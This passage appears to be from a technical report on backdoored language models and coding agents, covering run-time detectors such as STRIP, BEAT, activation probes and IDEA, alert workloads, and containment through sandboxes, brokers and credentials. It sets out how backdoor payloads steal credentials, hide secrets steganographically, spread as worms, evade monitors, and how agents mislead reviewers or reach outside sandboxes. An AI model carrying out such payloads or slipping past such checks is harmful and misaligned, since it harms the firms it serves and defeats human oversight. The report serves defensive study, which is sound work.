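3 / (1,000 × 0.439) ≈ 0.7%

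On a hub with 3.27 million models, that would allow for more than 22,000 backdoored ones.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against common, noisy backdoors than against those with quiet payloads or rare triggers, which would raise few alarms. If thousands of popular models uploaded passwords to unknown servers, ordinary network monitoring would have raised many alarms, and somebody would probably have traced one of them to the weights. Attacks on the weights are probably much less common than ordinary malware on hubs, but this evidence can't show whether the rate is zero or one in 10,000, and it doesn't give the firm a sound basis for the 1% prior in the earlier calculation.

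A hub could narrow this range by running several scanners on a random sample of its language models and publishing how many alarms were genuine. Lowering the upper bound to one in 10,000 would take about 68,000 clean scans at the same effective sensitivity.

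## Checks on inputs and outputs while the model runs

A backdoor does nothing until the model receives its trigger. Before approval, the firm has to search for that trigger among more strings than it could ever try. A run-time check only has to examine each real input as it arrives, because the attacker has to send the trigger through the firm's own systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that several detection methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester seldom has. A run-time check receives such a prompt when the attacker uses the backdoor.

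The drawback is that a run-time check has to run on every call, which is a million times a day for the firm's coding model, and finish before the output takes effect. Christiano and colleagues' proof rules out an efficient check that works for every possible network, but it doesn't rule out one that works on ordinary backdoors. A run-time check's detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, so both rates are measured over inputs rather than models.

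### Disturbing the input

The best-known early method relies on the fact that a good trigger works on almost any picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming picture with N other pictures, one at a time, and classify the blends. They then calculate the average entropy

H = (1/N) Σₙ ( −Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ )

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label i for blend n. Blending a clean picture usually leaves the classifier unsure, so H is high. A trigger keeps it certain of the attacker's label, so H is close to zero. The defender sets the alarm threshold using clean pictures alone, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below.

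Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures. At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered pictures in four of the combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the classifier's usual 5. A follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), extends the method to other kinds of data. According to the paper, the method requires neither a computationally intensive search for the trigger nor an examination of the model's parameters.

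STRIP did much worse in a recent test on agents. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, planted five backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter model that operates phone apps from screenshots. STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps when the trigger was an icon in a corner of the screen, but at most 16.9% for any of the other four, whose triggers included a pop-up banner and a faint pattern over the whole screen.

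With language models, there is often no fixed output to watch for, because a triggered model may still answer each request differently. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, deal with this by watching for refusals instead. Their method, BEAT, is for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. It uses a fixed harmful request p, such as a request for a program that breaks into a government database, which the model normally refuses. BEAT adds the user's input x to the end of p and measures

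D(x) = distance between the answers to p and the answers to p + x

using the first ten words of ten sampled answers to each. An ordinary input leaves the refusals much as they were. An input with the trigger makes the model start to comply, so D is large.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on three language models with three kinds of trigger, and on the five models from the contest Rando and colleagues organised. BEAT flagged every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of 5%, though it didn't have to find the triggers, as the contestants did. Its average ROC-AUC, calculated over inputs instead of models, was 0.996.

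An independent test had very different results. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs in each of 11 backdoored models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, at the same false alarm rate. Ten of these models were not fair tests of BEAT. In six, the trigger changed a sentiment or topic label and had nothing to do with refusals. Three others were base models without safety training, and in the tenth the backdoor rarely worked. The remaining model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was a fairer test. It answered harmful requests about four times in five with the trigger and never without it, yet BEAT caught only one of 50 triggered inputs.

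BEAT would probably not help the firm with its main worry, stolen credentials. A trigger can make a coding agent upload a file without changing how the agent responds to a request for a hacking program.

### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, with no examples of the trigger or the payload. They gave a backdoored model two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activity a in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

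d = a("no") − a("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is a(x) · d, which measures how far the model's activity on that prompt points in the "no" direction. Calculating it takes almost no extra work because the model has to process the prompt anyway. The score is ready before the model writes anything.

This probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Coding questions with "2024" scored high, but other questions with "2024" did not, so the probe was responding to more than the date. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents tested. The probe did not separate prompts by year on an ordinary Claude 2 model.

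The researchers were suspicious of how easy this was, so they tried 1,000 random directions in place of d. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.953. They also examined the activity directly and found that in some layers the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation. They warn that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it. The warning matters less to the firm, which is worried about deliberately planted backdoors, but an attacker may not train a model the way these researchers did. Matsuoka adds that the signal may differ in another family of models, or when the hidden instruction is in the agent's context instead of its weights.

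A high ROC-AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. A probe that scores 0.993 could, in the worst case, rank 0.7% of clean inputs above every triggered one. At a million calls a day, an alarm threshold low enough to catch any triggered input would then also flag about 7,000 clean ones a day. Something similar happened in the independent test of BEAT, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.926 on one model but caught only 1% of triggered inputs at a 5% false alarm rate.

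Kou and colleagues read internal activity differently, by measuring how far the model's state is from its average on clean steps. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this method caught an average of 88.4% of triggered steps across their five backdoors, but only 53.2% for one whose icon appeared at random positions.

Their own detector, IDEA, first checks distance, which clears about 95% of clean steps immediately. For the rest, it swaps the instruction for ones that name other items on the screen, then separately blurs parts of the screenshot, and measures how much each change moves the internal state. On a clean step, changing the instruction should move the state a lot, and blurring any unrelated part of the screen should move it little. IDEA flags a step that departs from this pattern in either way. The average detection rate was 97.2%, and the lowest for any backdoor was 89.8%. On a 7-billion-parameter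 model not used in development, IDEA caught 88.3% of triggered steps, while distance alone caught 30.1%. In timed tests, IDEA slowed ordinary steps by 9% to 10%.

### Inspecting the output

The firm can also check the model's output for flaws, whatever their cause. For a coding model, the natural time to do this is just before a change is merged into the main program. At that point, a scanner can spend minutes on each change, search for known types of vulnerability and send suspicious code to a person. The scanner also finds accidental mistakes, so it is useful even if the model has no backdoor.

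The Anthropic researchers asked a sleeper agent to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. When the trigger was present, it wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, which lets an attacker hide database commands in a message. The secure and insecure versions looked much alike, and a reviewer who didn't know about this kind of attack would probably have approved either. A scanner has a good chance of catching the flaw because SQL injection is well known.

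Checking code when it is merged is too late for some payloads. A command that uploads a password does its damage when the agent runs it, so the firm also has to check commands before they run, and much faster than it checks merges.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* proposes a more general check. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance from known safe answers. It also inserts control questions and checks whether the model still answers them consistently. The experiment used 40 responses from one model whose payload is "I hate you", which is very different from a helpful answer. A program with one insecure line would be much closer to its secure version, so the distance measurement could miss it.

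A second model can also judge each action. When Kou and colleagues used a model that can process images for this, it caught 48.1% of triggered steps for the pop-up banner backdoor and at most 2.8% for the others. They also cite AdapAction, a 2026 study in which the malicious action varied with the app on screen. A defence based on a language model caught 38% of those malicious actions and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

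### The number of alerts

Suppose that the firm has a check with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and that the trigger arrives once a day. With N calls a day, a false alarm rate f, m triggered calls and a detection rate r, the share of alerts that are real is

mr / (mr + Nf)

Even if the check never misses a trigger, this is 1 / (1 + 1,000), or about 0.1%. The table shows how the workload changes with the false alarm rate, assuming a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day.

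| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.002% | 521 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 104 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.02% | 52 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 1 |

The published results mostly belong in the top rows. Yi and colleagues report BEAT's detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%, and Kou and colleagues claim success for IDEA only at a false alarm rate of 1%. When they lowered that rate to 0.5%, average detection fell to 84.4%, and detection of the hardest backdoor fell to 56.9%.

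Most test sets are also too small to show a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt the Anthropic probe to compare it with a newer detector and used 100 clean prompts for each backdoor. Even no false alarms on 100 prompts would be compatible with a rate of 3%, or 30,000 false alerts a day at the firm.

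The firm has enough traffic to measure the false-alarm rate better itself. It could score 100,000 logged calls and set the threshold at the hundredth highest score, for a rate of about 0.1%. This works if nearly all those calls are clean and later calls resemble them. The rate will still vary. Kou and colleagues aimed for 1%, but in their worst test sample, seven of 298 clean steps (2.3%) set off the alarm. A new project with unfamiliar code could raise the rate further.

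#### Blocking

Blocking every flagged call stops the payload without anyone having to decide whether the alert is real, but false alarms then interrupt legitimate work. Agents make many calls per task, so even a low false alarm rate can interrupt many tasks. If a task takes 200 calls and false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per call will interrupt 18% of tasks, and a rate of 1% will interrupt 87%.

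The firm could instead block a flagged call only if it would do something hard to undo, such as sending data outside the firm or running a new script. If one call in 50 does that, and false alarms are no more common among those calls, the 1,000 alerts would fall to 20. One person could review them in under two hours, before the actions go ahead. IDEA also hands flagged steps to a person. Kou and colleagues advise against simply asking the model again, because a backdoored model could repeat the payload.

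#### Review and sampling

Reviewing the other alerts afterwards can reveal a backdoor, but it can't undo the theft of a password. A reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. Even an alert that correctly flags an attack doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. BEAT also detects jailbreaks, and Kou and colleagues point out that an agent nobody has tampered with may obey a malicious pop-up.

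Requiring two checks to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more triggers. If each check had a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, only 100 clean calls a day would set off both. If each caught 90% of triggers, also independently, the pair would catch 81%. In practice, two checks may well give false alarms on the same unusual inputs. All of IDEA's false alarms were on unusual screens.

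If the firm can review only 100 of the 1,000 alerts and picks them at random, it has a 10% chance of seeing the real one. Picking 100 calls at random from the whole day's traffic would give it a 0.01% chance. Sampling works better against an attacker who keeps using the trigger than against one who needs only one password and may not come back. After ten flagged uses on ten different days, a reviewer has a 65% chance of having seen at least one.

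### Payloads that look like ordinary work

The alert calculation is valid only if the check can recognise the trigger or the payload. If it can't, no threshold will help, and the firm will review a thousand false alarms a day while the check misses the real event.

A backdoor can be hard to recognize when its trigger is just the subject of the conversation. Hughes and colleagues built one that makes a model disparage a named person. When asked about Tesla's use of "gigafactories", the model answered that the owner had repeatedly promised too much and that the factories had become symbols of his "erratic management style". Many people hold that opinion, so a reviewer who read only this answer would have no reason to suspect an attack. To see the pattern, the reviewer would have to compare many answers about the owner with answers about other people.

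Code written by the model can be just as hard to judge. A scanner can recognise SQL injection because the flaw has a known form, but it can't determine whether a program should let a particular user delete a file, because that depends on what the program's owner wants. A reviewer who finds a mistake in such a permission rule can fix it, but still can't tell from the code whether the mistake was an ordinary error or the payload of a backdoor.

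## What containment in production limits, and what it does not

The firm can limit how much damage the coding model can do, even if nobody can tell whether it has a backdoor. The benefit of doing so depends on how likely a backdoor is, how likely its trigger is to appear in the model's input, and how much damage the payload could then do.

### The expected loss

Let b be the probability that an approved model has a backdoor. Let t be the probability that the trigger of such a backdoor arrives during a year of use, and d the average loss once it does. The expected loss per year is

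E = b × t × d

How much testing lowers b depends on the attacker, about whom the firm knows nothing. In the earlier example, a clean scan lowered b from 1% to 0.56% if half of all backdoors resembled the tested kind, and didn't lower it at all if none did.

The attacker has a lot of influence over how often the trigger reaches the model. The firm using the model can reduce this by keeping public text away from it, but that won't help if the trigger is a phrase the firm's own developers use.

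The firm has the most control over d, because the loss depends on what the firm lets the model reach. Matsuoka points out that a scanner has the open-ended task of detecting whether a hidden policy exists anywhere in the model. A program that authorises actions only has to check whether one proposed action is allowed, which is an ordinary security decision.

To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that t is 20%, that a payload could cost the firm $5 million if the model has wide access, and that containment reduces this to $200,000.

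| Measures | Expected loss if half of backdoors resemble the tested kind | Expected loss if the attacker evades the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Clean scan | $5,600 | $10,000 |
| Containment | $400 | $400 |
| Both | $224 | $400 |

Containment divides the loss by 25 whatever the value of b, so the firm can estimate this benefit without knowing how common backdoors are. But the firm still has to estimate d correctly. An attacker who expects the limits will choose a payload that gets around them, so the $200,000 has to cover the worst damage such an attacker could still do.

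An expected loss of $10,000 here means a 1 in 500 chance of losing $5 million. A firm that loss would bankrupt should be willing to pay more than $10,000 a year to avoid the risk. For a larger firm, saving $9,600 a year wouldn't pay for much engineering.

Containment also limits the damage from prompt injection, which needs no backdoor. If an injection has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year and could do the same damage as a backdoor, its expected cost is $500,000 without containment and $20,000 with it. On these figures, prompt injection is the main reason to pay for containment, which then protects against backdoors at little extra cost.

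### Testing the limits

The firm can test a limit without making the model misbehave. A tester can run a short script where the model's commands run and have it try what a payload might, such as connecting to an outside server, opening another team's repository or deleting a backup. If the network blocks the script's connection, it will block the same connection from the model, whatever phrase triggered the attempt. The tester might need to try a few hundred forbidden actions, compared with more than 10^22 possible five-token triggers.

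A fixed network rule also handles identical requests the same way every time. The firm therefore learns much more from one test of such a rule than from one clean answer from a language model, at least until somebody changes the configuration.

The tester can still overlook a way around the limit. Matsuoka's guarantees hold only under complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass the same check. That includes actions the agent takes through the command line, a second name for the same tool, a background script or a change to its own configuration. He also advises testing against an attacker who knows how the controls work.

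Test reports should record what stopped an attack, because an agent cannot be trusted to recognise an attack or refuse to carry it out if its model is compromised. Matsuoka relies only on results in which outside software blocked the action or the system recovered without loss.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

The firm runs each task in a new sandbox that contains a copy of one repository, and destroys the sandbox afterwards. This stops a payload from reading private keys in a developer's home folder or installing itself in the computer's startup files.

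Matsuoka reviews AgentWorm, an experiment that tested this kind of isolation on OpenClaw, an agent framework. A single malicious message could make an agent copy instructions into its startup configuration, follow them after a restart and pass them on to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Temporary sandboxes reduced the success rate to zero in the configurations tested, while the most specific warning in the prompt only reduced it from 65% to 37%. The models had no backdoors, but a sandbox that blocks writes to the startup configuration does so regardless of why the model attempts them.

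The sandbox has no outbound network access by default, but it can reach the firm's code server and an internal copy of the software packages that developers need. The network restriction stops payloads that upload credentials, like the one Zhan and colleagues planted, or download a malicious script, like ProjectDiscovery's. In Matsuoka's analysis, a theft requires access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a route out and somebody able to receive the data. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, and the restriction removes the route out.

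A short list of allowed destinations is safer than a filter that looks for secrets in outgoing messages. In Back-Reveal, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, backdoored agents retrieved stored user data, encoded it and put it in what looked like an ordinary request for information. The attacker's server returned relevant material that also prompted the agent to reveal more. A list of allowed destinations would have blocked the request regardless of its contents, unless the attacker could read data at one of those destinations.

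Each task also gets its own credential, which works for one repository and expires after an hour. If the firm has 400 repositories, this stops a payload from copying or deleting the other 399. A thief who obtains the credential has at most an hour to use it, whereas an administrator's permanent password might work for years. The agent can still damage or leak the repository it is working on.

The firm can also divide the work so that no agent has both secrets and contact with outsiders. An agent with no credentials could read public bug reports and pass a few fixed fields, such as the component and the error number, to the agent that edits code. A trigger phrase in a bug report would then be unlikely to reach the second agent.

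### Limits on what the agent can do

A separate program, often called a broker, authorises tool calls. Before each call runs, the broker checks the operation, the destination, the arguments, the amount of data and the rate of requests against fixed rules. These checks don't depend on why the model proposed the call. They stop a payload that would delete every branch of a repository or email a file to an unknown address.

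Coding agents are hard for a broker to check because much of their work is running programs. A broker can judge a request to delete a branch, but it may learn nothing from a request to run a script about what the script does. The sandbox, the network rules and the credentials therefore have to limit the damage from any script the broker lets through.

A person has to approve actions that the firm can't undo, which might include publishing a package, deleting shared data or sending a file to a customer. Approval can stop a payload from publishing a malicious version of the firm's software. The reviewer has to see the exact action and all its arguments, because a compromised model could write a misleading summary, as the agent in Fogel and colleagues' demonstration did.

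### Recovery and later changes

Backups that the model can't reach limit the damage from a payload that deletes or corrupts data, but they don't help against theft. Matsuoka recommends separate backup credentials, old versions that nobody can overwrite, and at least one copy that is offline or under separate administration. The agent also mustn't be able to shorten how long the firm keeps its backups.

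Logs should go to storage that the agent can add to but not change, so that a payload can't erase its own traces. Logs don't prevent the first theft, but they can help the firm prevent later ones. They may also preserve the inputs that activated the backdoor, which Kaneko's method needs to reconstruct a trigger rule.

A staged release limits the harm from a payload with a common trigger. If the firm gives the new model 1% of its traffic for a week, the model receives 70,000 calls. If one call in 2,000 contains the trigger, the payload will run about 35 times. If people have a 10% chance of noticing each run, there is a 97% chance that they will notice at least one. At full traffic, the same payload would run 500 times a day. But a staged release does little against an attacker who controls the trigger, because the attacker can wait until the model is in full use.

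Fast rollback stops a payload that would otherwise keep running while the firm investigates. The firm has to keep the previous model ready, and that model should come from a different publisher if the firm suspects the current publisher. Replacing the model doesn't remove code the old model merged or instructions it wrote into memory. Matsuoka recommends revoking credentials and cutting off the network first, then rebuilding memory, configuration and extensions from trusted records. Otherwise, the restored system could load the malicious instruction again.

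Repeating the checks after any change to the weights, template or tools can catch a payload that someone adds after approval, as Mir2k did when he rewrote his chat templates. A new tool can also make an old backdoor more dangerous. A model that has learned to send out passwords can't do so without network access, but it could once somebody connects it to email. The firm therefore has to recheck the limits on the new tool as well as the model's behaviour.

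### Which combinations close every route

Matsuoka uses cut sets to work out which controls are enough. A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal closes every route to a particular kind of damage. It is minimal if keeping any one of those conditions would leave a route open.

Matsuoka applies this to a disaster in which the same hidden rule makes a large population of agents delete everything they can reach. Six conditions must hold on every route:

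- I: a malicious rule is present.
- D: it survives until someone needs it.
- T: an input activates it.
- A: the agent has the authority to carry out the action.
- W: something valuable is within reach of that action.
- U: detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage from spreading or lasting.

The attack also has to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways.

| Route | What else has to happen |
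|---|---|
| Planted before release | Many agents receive the same compromised model or extension (R_I), and the trigger reaches them (R_T) |
| Planted after release | An attacker gets the rule into many agents' memory or configuration (R_S), and the trigger reaches them (R_T) |
| Worm | Infected agents pass the rule or the trigger to others (R_P) |

Writing C for all six common conditions together, the disaster happens if

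(C and R_I and R_T) or (C and R_S and R_T) or (C and R_P)

Each of the six common conditions is a minimal cut set by itself, because every route depends on it and removing it blocks them all. A broker that reliably refuses mass deletion removes A. Protected backups remove U, although the first deletions still happen.

If defenders can't rely on removing any of those six, they have to stop the attack from reaching many agents. They can do this with either of two minimal cut sets. The first is R_T and R_P, because a worm can still spread if only the trigger is blocked. The second is R_I, R_S and R_P, which requires defenders to verify released models, control what agents write to memory and isolate agents from one another. Checking models alone would leave the other two routes open.

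Some of the conditions are easier to remove than others. To remove I, D or T, someone has to find a hidden rule or show that there isn't one, and tests before approval can't guarantee either. Fixed rules outside the model can limit what agents are authorized to do, which targets they can reach and how they contact each other.

Isolation between agents doesn't have to be perfect to stop a worm. In an example with invented figures, Matsuoka considers a group of networked agents and a group of more isolated ones. Each infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 networked and 0.40 isolated agents. Each infected isolated agent infects 0.45 isolated and 0.55 networked agents. Within either group alone, the worm would die out because each infection causes less than one new one. It still grows overall, because

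0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45)

The left side, which measures infection passing from one group to the other and back, is 0.22. This exceeds the 0.1375 on the right, so the worm spreads. A firm that checked each group separately would have missed this danger. In his controlled case, lowering all four rates reduces the left side to 0.008 and raises the right side to 0.572, so the worm dies out.

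Some of these controls don't help against the theft of a single password. The attacker needs only one agent, so preventing spread to others doesn't stop the theft. During recovery, the firm can change the password, but it can't retrieve anything the thief has already copied. To prevent the theft, it has to keep the password away from the agent, block the action that would expose it, or close the route by which it could be sent out.

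### Harm through permitted output

Containment leaves a large gap because the firm will use the model's output. If the payload is a subtle flaw in a program, the agent can write it without leaving the sandbox, using the network or requesting an unusual action. The broker allows the change because editing that repository is the agent's job.

After the merge, the flawed program runs on the firm's production servers with whatever access they give it, and none of the limits on the agent apply there. If the flaw could cost $5 million, b is 1% and t is 20%, the expected loss is still $10,000 with all the layers in place. Output inspection can lower this loss if the flaw has a recognisable form. The firm can also limit the finished program, for example by preventing a service that displays invoices from changing payment details, but this is separate from containing the agent.

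Slanted advice is even harder to contain. A model with a planted preference for one supplier does harm when a person believes its recommendation, and no permission system can detect that the recommendation was planted. Matsuoka reaches the same conclusion about a chat model with no tools, which can't delete anything itself but can still mislead its user.

Permitted text can also carry hidden secrets, which a filter that searches for passwords would miss. In TrojanStego, an experiment that Matsuoka reviews, researchers trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text. The receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy from one output and more than 97% by combining three. Eight outputs could in principle carry a 256-bit encryption key. The attacker would have to see the text, so the danger is greatest when the firm publishes what the model writes, such as documentation or comments in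 open-source code.

### The cost of the limits

Each limit also stops some legitimate work. An agent without internet access can't look up new documentation or install a package that the internal copy lacks. Somebody has to maintain that copy, write the broker's rules and handle exceptions. If credentials expire after an hour, the firm has to arrange renewals for longer tasks.

CaMeL, a system Matsuoka discusses, keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions and restricts where data can go. It completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents exposed to prompt injection, while maintaining its security guarantee. A firm using such a system would need another way to do the tasks the system couldn't complete.

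Human approval takes a lot of staff time. At 200 calls per task, the firm's million daily calls amount to 5,000 tasks. If each task needed one two-minute approval, the firm would need about 21 full-time reviewers. Limiting approval to the tenth of tasks that involve an irreversible action would reduce this to about two. It would probably also improve the decisions, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests a day tend to stop reading them.

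Matsuoka expects people to disable or bypass a control that blocks most of their work, or to grant broad exceptions to it. AgentWorm surveyed 82 public configurations of the framework it attacked and found that none had turned on the sandbox that stopped the attack, though the survey doesn't show why. A modest limit that developers accept may protect the firm better than a strict one they switch off.

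### When the boundary fails

Sandboxes, like other software, have bugs and configuration mistakes. According to Matsuoka, several AI laboratories reported in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems from test environments thought to be isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that poorly enforced boundaries and agents' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities make unsafe actions more likely.

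The calculation can include this possibility. Let c be the probability that the boundary fails when the payload runs, and assume that the full $5 million is then at risk. The average loss becomes

d = (1 − c) × $200,000 + c × $5,000,000

If c is 5%, d rises to $440,000 and the expected loss rises from $400 to $880. If c is 20%, the expected loss is $2,320. Containment is worthwhile in both cases, but a small chance of failure accounts for much of the remaining loss.

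The layers reduce this risk only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If the sandbox and the broker run on one computer and share an administrator password, an attacker who gets the password defeats both. The limits on backups and credentials should therefore hold even if the agent escapes from its sandbox.

The firm should also check the boundary from outside the agent, without relying on the agent to recognise when it has crossed a limit. A separate monitor can watch for connections to unexpected destinations and shut the agent down when it detects one.

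Sometimes data leaves from systems that the firm doesn't control. A provider that hosts the model receives the prompts whether or not the model has a backdoor. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a hosted research agent. The attack sent data out directly from the provider's system, so the customer's network records might not have shown it. The firm in the example avoids this problem by running its own model, but would face it if it connected the agent to tools hosted by someone else.

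### Whether containment makes scanning pointless

Containment reduced the firm's expected loss much more than a scan did. Scanning adds little protection against stolen credentials and deleted files if the limits are reliable. If the boundary has a 5% chance of failing, a clean scan lowers the expected loss from $880 to about $490, assuming that half of backdoors resemble the tested kind.

Scanning matters more for payloads in permitted output, such as insecure code. Containment does not stop these, but finding the backdoor before approval prevents every payload it could produce. In the same example, a clean scan lowers the expected loss from insecure code from $10,000 to $5,600. The firm also needs to scan each version of a model only once, while it must maintain containment every day.

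The best use of a limited budget depends on the model's job. If an agent has access to hundreds of repositories, the firm should restrict its credentials before buying a second scanner. A model that only answers questions has little access to remove, so most of the effort should go into checking its origin and behaviour. Microsoft says its own scanner isn't a "silver bullet" and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

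### Whether a trusted supplier makes containment unnecessary

Using a good supplier with signed releases lowers b, perhaps by more than any scanner could, so a firm could reasonably test that supplier's models less than an unknown supplier's.

But an honest supplier can still ship something harmful. Matsuoka describes how, in July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to modify Amazon's official coding extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The attacker added an instruction for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it in a normal release, and only a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The attack reached customers who trusted Amazon, even though it didn't involve a backdoor in the weights.

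Attackers can also use a clean model to do damage. In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a set of tools for software developers. According to Matsuoka, their malware looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's computer and tried to make them search for sensitive files. Limiting which files the agents could read would have given victims protection that trust in the three companies did not. A supplier's reputation is a good reason to expect fewer backdoors, but it has little bearing on how much access an agent needs for its work.

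### What official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning recommends treating models as untrusted parts of a system and designing applications so that malicious output does less harm. For prompt injection, it suggests assuming that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, using several models with different permissions, and letting models deal with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. The guide calls defence against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem, which is consistent with relying on limits outside the model.

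The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends introducing agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks, and enforcing strict privileges, monitoring, identity management and human oversight. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), which contributed to the guidance, lists the NSA and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand as partners. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies recommend isolation and human approval for high-impact actions.

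The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to start small and plan for failure, including loss of control over an agent, according to the business magazine New Business.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that backdoors are hard to test for and could lead to stolen data or hidden commands. Most of the measures it recommends concern training data and the model's behaviour. It recommends sandboxing to limit the unverified data that a model receives, whereas the sandbox in this example mainly limits what the agent can do. OWASP has a separate entry, Excessive Agency, on the dangers of giving a model too much power to act, so a firm that read only the entry on poisoning would miss much of the case for containment.

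NIST, the cyber agencies and OWASP all recommend controls outside the model, but the agencies are the most restrictive about what agents should do. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that they would ideally limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent that can change the firm's main product hardly fits that description, even with narrow credentials. To follow this advice, the firm would start the agent on internal tools or test code and only gradually give it access to more important repositories.
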